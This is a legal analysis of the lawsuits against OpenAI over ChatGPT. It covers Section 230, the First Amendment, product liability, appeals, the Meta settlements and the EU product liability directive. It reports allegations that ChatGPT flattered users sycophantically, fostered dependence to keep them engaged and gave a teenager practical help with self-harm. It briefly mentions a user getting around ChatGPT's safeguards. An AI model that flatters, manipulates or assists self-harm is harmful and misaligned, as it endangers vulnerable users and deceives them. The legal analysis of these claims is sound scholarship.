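Section 230 should still protect OpenAI in some situations, such as when ChatGPT quotes a web page word for word, much as a search engine does. Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley argued in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) that whether Section 230 applies may depend on such technical details. But the San Francisco plaintiffs mostly complain about sentences that ChatGPT composed for one person.

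### What OpenAI has pleaded and judges have decided

OpenAI's November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit said Section 230 barred their claims, NBC News reports in *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. Two years earlier, when a senator asked Sam Altman whether the law applied to OpenAI's product, he replied, "I don't think Section 230 is even the right framework", according to Semafor's *A new lawsuit against OpenAI could challenge rule protecting online content* (2025). Altman's answer doesn't stop the company from using the defence, but the plaintiffs will certainly quote it.

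No court appears to have ruled on OpenAI's plea. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, writes that courts have "rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots", which is an overstatement. Kempe notes that Judge Conway did not address Section 230 in *Garcia*. Semafor reported that Character.AI had raised the defence in that case, but Pete Furlong, a researcher who worked on the case against the company, told Fortune (2025) that it had not. He took this as a sign that some companies doubt the defence would work. Character.AI may also have wanted a judge to consider its First Amendment argument first.

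In two other chatbot cases, judges relied on ordinary defamation law. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia because ChatGPT had told a journalist that Walters was being sued for embezzlement. OpenAI won in May 2025. Its lawyers at Gibson Dunn (2025) called the case the first of its kind against an AI developer. The judge found, among other things, that the journalist had not believed the answer. On 24 July 2026, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google over false accusations by its chatbot Bard. Judge Meghan Adams wrote that the case might eventually require "a deep dive into those novel issues", but that ordinary precedents were enough for now, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

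The rulings that come closest to applying Section 230 to a model's own writing concern advertisements. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), a federal court in northern California considered whether Meta had enhanced or revised other people's advertisements with generative AI so much that it had helped create them. Crowell & Moring's lawyers say that the court set no fixed rule and treated the extent of Meta's contribution as a question of fact. In 2024, the same court let the social network X keep its Section 230 protection where X had used generative AI only to moderate posts. ChatGPT contributes far more to its replies than Meta did to those advertisements.

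Even defence lawyers see judges becoming less willing to end such cases early, a trend described in an article that Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) summarizes. Blavin argued *Lemmon* for Snap, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the trend. A Munich court reached the same result about authorship without Section 230, holding that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, are Google's own content, as Techdirt's *liability* coverage explains.

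The Ninth Circuit also made Section 230 less valuable on 10 August 2026, when it ruled that the statute is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *section 230* coverage, called this a huge change because companies valued the statute mainly for ending weak cases early. The Ninth Circuit had described Section 230 as a defence in the first version of its *Barnes* opinion, then deleted the passage weeks later. Judge Schulman applies California procedure and can still consider Section 230 on a demurrer. He must also follow the California Supreme Court, which read the statute broadly in 2006, but that ruling protected a woman who had reposted another person's article.

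Ganesh's prediction that the defence will fail therefore looks sound, but the reason given in the National Law Review, that the plaintiffs focus on design features, is the weaker of two. The parties can still argue over which claims are really about content. The stronger reason is that even a claim openly about content should survive Section 230 if ChatGPT wrote the content.

### Who has a right to speak or listen

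The same fact helps OpenAI with its other defence, because the First Amendment protects a company's own expression. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia treated TikTok's video recommendations as the company's own expression and therefore denied it Section 230 protection. OpenAI can plead both defences, but arguing that ChatGPT's replies express the company's views makes it harder to claim that they are someone else's information.

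The argument that a company has a right to speak through a model starts with the choices its staff make when they select the training text, write the rules and decide which answers to reward. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, made this argument in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), filed in *Garcia*. FIRE said that a model transmits its developer's expression, that users add their own through their prompts, and that the result is "collaborative, but unquestionably expressive".

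That argument is harder to make because nobody at OpenAI chose, read or approved what ChatGPT wrote to Jacob Irwin about his theory of physics. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar problem in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about how social media companies arrange posts. A company makes an expressive choice when it programs an algorithm to remove particular messages, but Barrett asked whether the same is true when it tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and lets the tool decide what that means. The plaintiffs can use her question, though it is in some tension with their claim that OpenAI "engineered" ChatGPT to flatter. The more deliberately the company shaped ChatGPT's replies, the more they look like the company's expression.

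A user's right to receive speech does not depend on whether the company is speaking. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to request foreign communist mail before the post office would deliver it. The Americans had a First Amendment right to receive the mail, even if the foreign senders had none. OpenAI could likewise argue that large damages would lead it to restrict ChatGPT's responses to everyone, including users who want to discuss grief or write about suicide. It would be relying mainly on the rights of people outside the lawsuits, since Irwin is suing over the messages he received.

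Scholars disagree about whether a model's output is speech. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that the First Amendment generally protects it. They accept that an AI program has no rights, and base the protection on the rights of the company that made it and of users who want to read its output or use it to express themselves. Peter Salib replies in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a company does not communicate any particular message through a model that can write almost anything. He adds that users' right to listen does not make output speech when no person is speaking.

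Volokh and his co-authors have the better argument about users' rights. People read ChatGPT's answers for information and ideas, and a state that banned a chatbot from criticizing its governor would be engaging in censorship, even if no human had written the criticism. Salib's argument is stronger against the company's claim to be the speaker. But even if the output is speech, it is not automatically immune from liability. Volokh himself argued in *Large Libel Models?* (2023) that AI companies can be liable when their programs defame people.

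### What Garcia decided

Character.AI asked Judge Conway to dismiss the claims over Sewell Setzer's death. In its motion, reproduced in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company argued that the First Amendment "prohibits tort liability" for allegedly harmful speech. According to the Daily Journal, Blavin, who also represented Character.AI, argued that the suit threatened "the public's right to receive protected speech". The company also compared its chatbots' conversations with video games and other media that the First Amendment already protects.

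In May 2025, Conway held that Character.AI could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech. She thought the company had compared itself with protected media without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM" were speech. According to the Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers represented Sewell's mother, Conway relied on Barrett's doubts in *Moody*.

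Conway's ruling left three questions open. She did not rule that a chatbot's output can never be speech, and evidence about how Character.AI worked might have changed her mind. FIRE complained that she had not considered the developer's own right to speak. Because she did not treat the output as speech, she also never had to decide whether the First Amendment would have blocked the claims if it were. The case then settled, so she never returned to these questions.

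OpenAI may get its own First Amendment ruling in the suit over the Florida State University shooting. One victim's widow has argued that the company can't use the amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

### A song and a radio contest

If Schulman decides that ChatGPT's replies are speech, he will have to choose between two lines of California cases. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old with serious emotional problems sued Ozzy Osbourne and his record company. Their son had killed himself while listening to Osbourne's music, and one of the songs was called "Suicide Solution". The Court of Appeal applied the incitement test, which the Supreme Court had devised for political speeches. It held that the First Amendment protected the songs because they were neither intended nor likely to make a listener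 kill himself immediately.

The ChatGPT plaintiffs could rarely meet that test, because they would have to prove that OpenAI intended to cause a suicide, and their complaints mostly accuse it of wanting users to keep talking. If the rule in *McCollum* covered every ChatGPT reply, most claims about the content of conversations would fail.

The other precedent is the California Supreme Court's decision in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A Los Angeles radio station with a large teenage audience announced where its disc jockey was driving and offered cash to the first listener to reach him. Two teenagers raced after him in separate cars, and one of them forced another driver, Ronald Weirum, off the road and killed him. The station argued that the First Amendment protected its broadcast. Justice Mosk rejected this argument in a few lines, writing that the amendment does not allow physical injury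 "merely because achieved by word, rather than act". The station was liable because it could foresee the race that its contest encouraged.

The court in *McCollum* said *Weirum* did not apply because Osbourne had recorded his songs years earlier and there was no "dynamic interaction with, or live importuning of, particular listeners". That reasoning is very useful to the ChatGPT plaintiffs, because ChatGPT answered Adam Raine within seconds, in messages written for him alone. CBS also knew nothing about the young man who bought its records, while OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of Raine's messages about self-harm.

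OpenAI can reply that California courts have since read *Weirum* narrowly. It can argue that the station offered money for a dangerous race, whereas ChatGPT offered live conversation, which can be about ideas just as a record can. This reply is stronger in some cases than in others. Mathias Habib's family says that his conversations with ChatGPT covered suffering and human flourishing, which is close to what a philosophy book or a bleak song might do. Irwin's chats about physics were also largely about ideas, although ChatGPT also praised him personally.

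The Raines allege that ChatGPT gave Adam practical help with self-harm as well as sympathy, which makes their claim less like *McCollum*. That difference could matter because of a Minnesota case against William Melchert-Dinkel, who had posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged strangers to kill themselves. In 2014 the state's Supreme Court struck down the parts of a criminal law that banned advising or encouraging suicide, but upheld the ban on assisting it, even when the assistance consisted only of words. A California judge need not follow that decision and would be considering damages instead of prison. But under the same distinction, the Raines' allegations of help would survive even if the First Amendment protected everything else ChatGPT wrote to Adam.

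### Memory, session length and flattery

The plaintiffs can avoid much of this argument by targeting features that work the same way whatever ChatGPT is discussing. Courts examine a law far more strictly when it penalizes speech for its content than when it regulates, say, the hours when loudspeakers may operate. A duty to interrupt conversations after several hours resembles the loudspeaker rule because it would apply regardless of topic. A claim about memory raises a similarly small First Amendment problem, because the jury would consider whether OpenAI should have kept notes about a user's breakup by default, and OpenAI could delete the notes without banning any subject.

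Judge Kuhl accepted this kind of reasoning in the *Social Media Cases*, holding that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred the general negligence claim. Claims about missing warnings are a little harder because they require a company to say something, but according to Mondaq, courts have declined to treat the First Amendment as a complete bar to these claims.

Even these claims raise some First Amendment problems. A session limit reduces how much a user can read, and a five-minute limit would ruin ChatGPT for many lawful purposes. OpenAI can also argue that long sessions and stored notes hurt people only through what ChatGPT then writes. That argument is weaker when the plaintiffs can show that the missing feature would have helped regardless of the next reply. For example, they might show that a break at two in the morning would have let Irwin sleep.

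A claim against the content of a reply is the hardest to justify. If a jury awards damages because ChatGPT told a user that life is mostly suffering, it punishes an idea that philosophers have defended for centuries. Companies would then make their chatbots avoid the subject.

Sycophancy falls between these two kinds of claim. It appears only in what ChatGPT writes, but it is not a point of view. If one user says he should leave his job and another in the same position says she should stay, a sycophantic model tells both that they are right. A rule against that behaviour would not suppress either opinion, so it is closer to a rule about how the machine works than to censorship. The plaintiffs can support this reading with OpenAI's account of the withdrawn update, which made the model more agreeable across many subjects.

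But jurors can't recognize flattery without judging the content of a reply. To decide that ChatGPT agreed too readily with Irwin, they have to conclude that his theory was wrong, or at least that an honest reader would have expressed doubt. That is easy with a faster-than-light drive, but much harder when a user asks for support in leaving a marriage or a church, where people disagree about what an honest friend would say. A broad duty not to flatter could also push companies to make their chatbots contradict users on such questions.

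The plaintiffs' safest course would be to define the defect as the training method and use the replies as evidence of its effects. They could follow *Lemmon*, in which the families did not blame Snap for publishing the picture that one of the young men sent shortly before the crash. Wardlaw treated the picture as evidence that the filter had encouraged the speeding, and wrote that this use did not give Snap immunity. Schulman could tell jurors to treat the chat logs the same way, though they may find that hard after reading hundreds of pages of Adam Raine's conversations.

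## How a trial-court case can change the law

Judge Schulman's rulings on these defences will not bind other judges, because a trial court's rulings are not precedent. A binding rule would have to come from a higher court. California has six appellate districts, and the coordinated suits came from counties in three of them. Judge Murphy's February order put all the suits under the First Appellate District, which sits in San Francisco.

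### Writs, appeals and published opinions

A party that wants to overturn a ruling before trial can ask the Court of Appeal for a writ, an order requiring the trial judge to do something different. The trial court is formally the opponent, which explains case names such as *McGhan Medical Corp. v. Superior Court*. The Court of Appeal refuses most of these requests without giving reasons, and such a refusal does not settle the legal question. Its judges are more willing to step in on new questions that affect many cases, such as the legal status of chatbots. Schulman could improve the odds of review by stating in his order, as a state statute allows, that there are substantial grounds for disagreement on the question and that an early answer would help end the litigation.

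Review by writ can still take years. In *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, the HIV drug litigation, the trial judge refused to end the cases without a trial, and Gilead asked for a writ. The Court of Appeal ruled in January 2024, and the California Supreme Court reversed that ruling two and a half years later.

Without a writ, the losing side has to wait for a final judgment to appeal. The coordinated suits remain separate, so one family could finish its trial and appeal while the others continue. But if Schulman rejected the Raines' product claims and kept a negligence claim, the Raines normally could not appeal until a jury had decided the rest of their case. If they won on negligence, they would have little reason to appeal the product ruling, and the appellate courts might never consider whether ChatGPT is a product.

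Even an appeal often produces no precedent. California's Court of Appeal publishes roughly one opinion in ten, and lawyers generally cannot cite the others. A published opinion binds every trial court in the state, although another appellate panel may disagree with it. The California Supreme Court's decisions bind both the trial courts and the Court of Appeal, but it agrees to hear only a few of every hundred cases brought to it.

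### What Schulman could decide before a trial

Three of Ganesh's four questions could come up on a demurrer:

- **Product or service.** Schulman could decide this early or postpone it. In November 2023 the San Diego Superior Court accepted an allegation that Uber's app is a product and left the proof for later. Judge Kuhl had dismissed the product claims against social media companies three weeks before.
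- **Section 230.** The complaints quote ChatGPT's messages and allege that OpenAI's model wrote them, so Schulman may need no more evidence to decide who supplied the words.
- **The First Amendment.** He could rule early on whether a model's output can be speech at all. How far OpenAI's staff shaped a particular reply depends on evidence.

The remaining question is how to judge a language model's design, and answering it requires expert evidence and probably a trial. *Barker* and *Soule* both reached the California Supreme Court through disputes over the trial judge's instructions to the jury. A rule for language models would probably arrive the same way, so courts will likely answer the question most specific to AI last.

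Some rulings can also be appealed sooner than others. If a judge dismisses a whole lawsuit, the plaintiff can appeal at once. If the judge lets it continue, the defendant usually has to go through discovery and a trial before appealing, unless an appellate court agrees to hear an earlier appeal. The earliest appellate rulings on chatbots may therefore come from cases that plaintiffs lost at the start, which tend to be the weaker ones.

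### Where a California rule would stop

Whether ChatGPT is a product is a question of state law. If the California Supreme Court answered it, federal judges applying California law would have to accept the answer. Judges in Florida or Texas would not have to, though they might find it persuasive. Courts in other states followed *Greenman* for this reason, although it did not bind them.

Section 230 and the First Amendment are federal law, so California's courts can settle their meaning only for California's trial courts, and only the US Supreme Court could settle it for the whole country. A California rule might not govern even every case in San Francisco, because Jacob Irwin lived in Wisconsin and Suzanne Adams died in Connecticut. If two states' laws conflict, Schulman may have to decide which one applies.

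### Two verdicts in two days

The litigation over social media and children is the closest comparison for the ChatGPT cases. Those plaintiffs also challenged design features, partly through a California coordinated proceeding, and their cases are several years further along.

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jurors awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). KSTE's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) puts Meta's share at 70%, or $4.2 million. Meta made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, which is more than $4.2 million every 40 minutes. The verdict matters to the company mainly because thousands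 of other people have brought similar claims.

On 9 June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta and YouTube both appealed in July. Throughout the trial, their lawyers had questioned whether the plaintiff's evidence strayed into content that Section 230 protects, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

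The first binding ruling to affect the ChatGPT cases may come from Kaley's case about Instagram. Appeals from Los Angeles go to the Second Appellate District. If that court publishes an opinion before the First District has considered ChatGPT, Schulman will have to follow it on any point the cases share. The opinion could settle how California's trial courts apply Section 230 to claims about design, but probably not whether software is a product, because Kuhl had removed the product claims and Kaley won on negligence.

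One day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found against Meta in the state attorney general's suit over harm to children's safety and mental health, and set a penalty of $375 million. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, most of it for treatment services for young people, according to Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). Lopez (2026), in *New Mexico AG claims 'victory' after judge orders Meta to pay*, reports that this order rests on public nuisance, a claim that someone has interfered with a right the whole community shares. Biedscheid also ordered Meta to delete some accounts. Investors seemed unconcerned by the combined $942 million, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

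New Mexico won far more in a separate case about privacy. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that on 21 October Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users. A jury had found almost 44 million violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act, about 20 for every resident. Mathew set the penalty at about $570 per violation instead of the $5,000 maximum, which would have totalled $219.5 billion. Meta's lawyer objected that the state had never shown that any New Mexican saw Meta's statements, relied on them or was harmed by them.

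The penalty is more than 4,000 times Kaley's award, although she had to prove that Meta had injured her. The state's attorney general says an appeal could take three or four years. It could also overturn or reduce the penalty. Meta owes 15% interest a year on the judgment, which reduces the advantage defendants usually gain from delay. If it appealed for three years and lost, simple interest would add $11.25 billion.

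### The first federal trials

The first federal test case against the social media companies was due to go to trial on 15 June (Bloomberg Law, *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms*, 2026), but the plaintiff, the Breathitt County School District in Kentucky, settled in May. Boninger (2026), in *Taken for a Googley Ride*, criticizes the district's agreement with Google and YouTube for entrenching Google's products in its schools and releasing the company from responsibility for future harm there. More than 1,600 districts have sued, and Boninger warns that the agreement could become a template for hundreds of them. If it does, the defendants will limit their future liability without any court changing the law.

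The trial that did begin, on 18 August in Oakland, involved claims by four states. It ended in its second week, before Mark Zuckerberg testified, when Meta settled with 47 states. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that Meta had told the court the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure legal experts called unlikely or impossible.

Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, of which $12 billion is guaranteed. It owes the other $5 billion or so only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). With a separate agreement in Texas, the total could reach about $18 billion (American Enterprise Institute, *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*, 2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the claims of individuals and school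 districts continue.

### What a settlement can do that a verdict can't

Kaley's jury could award money but could not tell Meta how to run Instagram. The settlement limits users under 18 to two hours a day unless a parent changes the setting, locks them out between midnight and 6 a.m., and stops notifications during school hours. Meta must also estimate users' ages to an agreed standard of accuracy and open its records to an independent auditor.

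*Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some critics think the states won concessions from Meta that would have violated the Constitution if a law or court had imposed them. Because Meta consented, a judge may never rule on whether those critics are right. A settlement can therefore set detailed rules for a product without changing the law.

The terms also have gaps. Teenagers still get a personalized feed and automatic playback unless they or their parents turn them off. Shahid (2026) argues in *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired* that most users keep the default settings, so Meta should have had to turn both off by default. Shahid works for Tech Justice Law, which is also suing OpenAI.

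A settlement normally binds only the parties, which makes the $5 billion condition unusual. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, describes it as a corporation paying state officials "a bounty" to impose rules on its competitors, and finds no precedent. TikTok copied the idea a month later in Alabama, where it will pay the state $116.2 million, and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok. OpenAI could offer similar terms to the states suing it, which would pressure Google and Anthropic without a ruling against either.

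Settlement terms can also influence later lawsuits. Shahid suggests that Meta's safeguards could become a technical "standard of care" elsewhere. In a negligence case, jurors may consider what similar companies do, although their practices do not decide what reasonable care requires. If Meta locks teenagers out at midnight, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that a night-time limit on ChatGPT is impractical.

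### Documents and insurance

Lawsuits can also change what companies do by exposing their internal records. In the New Mexico privacy case, Judge Mathew quoted a private email in which Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook should let users change their settings but "obviously don't encourage it". An email like that can damage a company's reputation whatever happens on appeal, and it can help lawyers in other states decide what to ask for. Settlement usually reduces this effect. A researcher quoted by Bansal and Hendrix says the states have to keep the Meta auditor's reports confidential. Parents may therefore never learn how well the new limits work.

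Insurers can react before any court rules. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes injuries arising from generative AI. A developer without cover has to pay claims itself, and one that wants cover may have to show the insurer its safety tests. This probably puts less pressure on OpenAI, which can raise billions from investors, than on a small company that builds a counselling app on OpenAI's model.

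The plaintiffs' theory also affects insurance. California bars insurers from covering harm that a policyholder causes wilfully, and its courts don't allow insurance for punitive damages. If the families persuade a court that OpenAI deliberately made users dependent, OpenAI may have to pay more of any award from its own funds.

### How Garcia ended

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Megan Garcia and, at about the same time, with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The terms were confidential. Google was a defendant because it had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders.

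Garcia settled about 15 months after she sued, before any trial. Because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed Judge Conway's ruling, but it still stands, so lawyers can keep citing it.

OpenAI, which faces many lawsuits, can likewise settle those most likely to produce a bad precedent and appeal in those it expects to win. It might pay the Raines, whose son was 16, and defend a case in which an adult had worked hard to get around ChatGPT's safeguards. Each family has only one case, and few parents would refuse a large payment so that an appellate court could clarify the law. If Ganesh is right that discovery will hurt OpenAI, the company will have more reason to settle, and the plaintiffs' strongest cases will be less likely to produce a binding rule.

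### Tobacco, asbestos and opioids

Ganesh compares the ChatGPT litigation with several mass torts, but these changed the law in different ways, and some hardly changed it at all.

Smokers began to sue cigarette companies in the 1950s, and for about four decades the companies paid them almost nothing. Jurors tended to blame smokers for choosing to smoke. In 1994 Mississippi became the first state to sue the companies for the cost of treating smokers, and other states followed. Documents that were leaked or released under court order then showed how much the companies had known about addiction and cancer. In 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion. Shahid notes that they also agreed to stop advertising on billboards and public transport.

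That agreement changed how companies sold cigarettes, but it was a contract and created no new legal test for whether a product is defective. Federal regulators got broad power over tobacco only when Congress gave it to them in 2009. People who call a lawsuit AI's "Big Tobacco moment" are therefore predicting a large settlement, which would not by itself rewrite products liability law.

Asbestos litigation gives Ganesh better support. Clarence Borel, who had installed insulation in Texas for more than 30 years, sued its makers in 1969. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held the makers strictly liable for failing to warn workers. The court expected them to know what an expert in their field would know and to test their products. The decision did not bind even Texas state courts, but lawyers across the country used it, and by 2002 about 730,000 people had filed asbestos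 claims.

Some of those claims produced further rules. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), a worker had breathed fibres from many products and could not show which of them had started his cancer. The California Supreme Court held that he needed to show only that a company's product had been a substantial factor in his risk of developing it. A change of that size for chatbots would justify Ganesh's subtitle, but the change in asbestos law came 24 years after *Borel* and took many appeals.

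A mass tort can also narrow the law, as the opioid litigation did in Oklahoma. In 2019 a judge there ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million, ruling that its marketing of opioids was a public nuisance. The state's Supreme Court reversed that order in 2021 and held that nuisance law does not cover the sale of lawful products. Even so, drug companies agreed to settlements worth more than $50 billion nationwide. New Mexico's $567 million order against Meta is also based on a public nuisance claim, so an appellate court there may face a similar question.

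A decision about federal law can also end years of state litigation. A San Francisco jury returned the first verdict over the weedkiller Roundup in 2018, and its maker later paid billions in settlements. In 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled against state-law claims over the product's labelling, according to Law360's *Top Personal Injury, Med Mal News* (2026). OpenAI's federal defences could likewise end the ChatGPT cases after many families have spent years in court.

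The comparison with asbestos litigation is weakest on causation. Asbestos causes nearly all cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer, so the diagnosis is strong evidence that asbestos was the cause. Suicide and psychosis have many causes and were common long before chatbots. Asbestos makers also could not have tried hundreds of thousands of cases, whereas OpenAI could afford to try several dozen. Finally, OpenAI may have replaced the model in question several times before an appellate court rules on it, while asbestos fibres stay the same for decades.

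In other respects the ChatGPT cases could move faster. Lawyers needed decades to obtain the tobacco companies' records, but the ChatGPT plaintiffs already have many of the conversations at issue, and OpenAI has published its own account of the sycophantic update. The alleged harm from ChatGPT also appears within months, while the evidence is still fresh, whereas asbestos workers often fell ill 30 years after exposure.

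### Courts that may rule first

Two federal cases could produce important rulings before Schulman does. One is the suit by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate, which claims negligence, failure to warn and a violation of California's Unfair Competition Law. When Judge Seeborg let it continue in April, he also rejected OpenAI's accusation that the family was shopping for a favourable court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Seeborg's reading of California law will not bind Schulman. But if the case reaches the Ninth Circuit, the judges there can ask the California Supreme Court to decide an unsettled point of state law, which would produce a binding answer much sooner than a trial and two appeals in the state courts.

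The other is *Joshi v. OpenAI*, the Florida suit over the shooting at Florida State University, which OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss. If the judge dismisses the whole case, the victim's widow can appeal immediately, and a federal appeals court might issue the first appellate ruling on OpenAI's liability for violence by a user. *Joshi* would be a poor case for settling the law for the San Francisco families, because the gunman's decision to shoot other people raises problems of duty and foreseeability that Irwin's case does not. A broadly worded ruling for OpenAI could still hurt Irwin, because Schulman might find it persuasive.

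State governments have also sued. Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026. According to Stan, its 83-page complaint calls ChatGPT dangerous and seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable, with possible penalties in the billions. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits.

The eight states rely mainly on consumer protection law. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states say OpenAI built a façade of safety that included an unfulfilled pledge to spend more computing power on safety research and an age rating that called its app suitable for children of 12 or 13. They also accuse the company of falsely calling ChatGPT "trustworthy and reliable", and they cite harms ranging from suicide to bad tax advice. They present sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged. Iowa has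 a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents, which are programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions.

These suits could avoid most of the obstacles facing the San Francisco cases. Section 230 does not protect a company's own advertising, and the First Amendment gives little protection to false claims made to sell something. As the $25 billion judgment against Meta shows, a state may also win a large penalty without proving that the company's statements injured any particular person.

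The states therefore have a good chance of getting the largest sums from OpenAI, and perhaps new limits on how ChatGPT treats children. They could do so without any judge deciding whether a chatbot is a product or how to tell whether its design is defective.

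## What legislatures have already decided

European legislators have answered one of the questions before Judge Schulman. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and holds its maker liable for a defect without proof of carelessness. The directive replaces a 1985 law, and the 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to change their own laws to match.

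The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. Its recitals, which are explanations that judges use to interpret it, cover software that people use through the cloud and treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The rules also apply to products that a business gives away, so it doesn't matter that many people use ChatGPT for free.

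But the same recital states that information is not a product, and gives e-books and media files as examples. This follows a 2021 case about an Austrian newspaper, whose columnist had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, which is close to what the American judges decided about the mushroom book in *Winter*.

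OpenAI could therefore argue in Europe that its software worked and that only the information was harmful. An injured user could answer that ChatGPT composes each reply by running a program, and that the recitals cover damage that software causes "through its execution". The recitals also make a manufacturer responsible for harm caused by unexpected behaviour if it designed the product to be able to develop such behaviour. The user seems to have the better argument, but the Court of Justice will probably have to settle the question.

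### A case like Adam Raine's in Germany

The directive would not have helped the Raines even if they had lived in Europe, because it covers only products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Suppose OpenAI releases a model in spring 2027, and a 16-year-old in Berlin dies late that year after conversations with it like those the Raines allege.

His parents would first have to show that the new law applies. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022 and could argue that it is still the same product, so the old law governs. The parents would argue that each new model is a new product. They could also rely on a recital that treats a substantially modified product as new from the date of the change, even if the change is a software update. However, an update generally counts as substantial only if it changes the product in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee and also creates or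 increases a danger. OpenAI would therefore have an incentive to argue that its new model was no more dangerous than the old one.

The injury itself would fit easily into the directive, which covers death and personal injury. It also covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health", so a user with a diagnosis like Jacob Irwin's could claim too. National rules may differ on this point, since the Dutch draft law did not expressly require medical recognition of psychological harm, according to Covington's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025).

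Next, the parents would have to prove that ChatGPT was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect. This resembles California's consumer-expectations test, but it also covers the technically complicated designs that *Soule* excludes from that test. The judge would consider foreseeable use, including children's foreseeable behaviour. OpenAI could not avoid liability by pointing to a warning, because a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. Nor could it use its terms of service to limit its liability to the family.

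OpenAI's later improvements would help the parents less under the directive than in a California strict liability case. A court applying the directive can't find a product defective solely because a better one exists or came later. It can consider a recall or similar safety measure by the manufacturer, such as OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophantic update, but the measure does not create a presumption of a defect.

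### Getting the evidence

In much of Europe, an injured person has little power to make a company hand over its files. The directive changes this by letting a claimant who presents a plausible case ask the court to order disclosure. The court can order only what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. If OpenAI failed to disclose relevant evidence after being ordered to, the court would presume that ChatGPT was defective.

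That is a strong incentive to cooperate, though the parents would still get less than Ganesh expects American plaintiffs to get. The recitals rule out general searches for material that might be useful, but they allow a judge to require a new document that organizes existing evidence, such as a table of test results from several versions of a model. European disclosure may go further than California's in one respect. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns companies that in many member states, legal privilege does not protect communications with their in-house lawyers.

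The rules may work differently across countries. Freeman and colleagues report that Denmark's draft expressly allows courts to order a company to compile new documents, while Finland's only lets courts decide how a company presents evidence it already has. A company's test records might therefore be easier to use in Denmark than in Finland.

### When a court can presume a defect or its effects

The parents would normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The directive includes several presumptions that could help them, but OpenAI could rebut each one.

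A court must presume a defect if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use. One example in the recitals is an exploding glass bottle. Practical help with self-harm from ChatGPT might qualify, particularly if OpenAI's own rules prohibited it. Flattery probably would not, because users can disagree about whether a reply was too kind.

A court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the injury. The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative systems that cause significant harm. The parents could try to rely on that ban, but they would have to show that it covers ChatGPT's behaviour and that it counts as such a rule.

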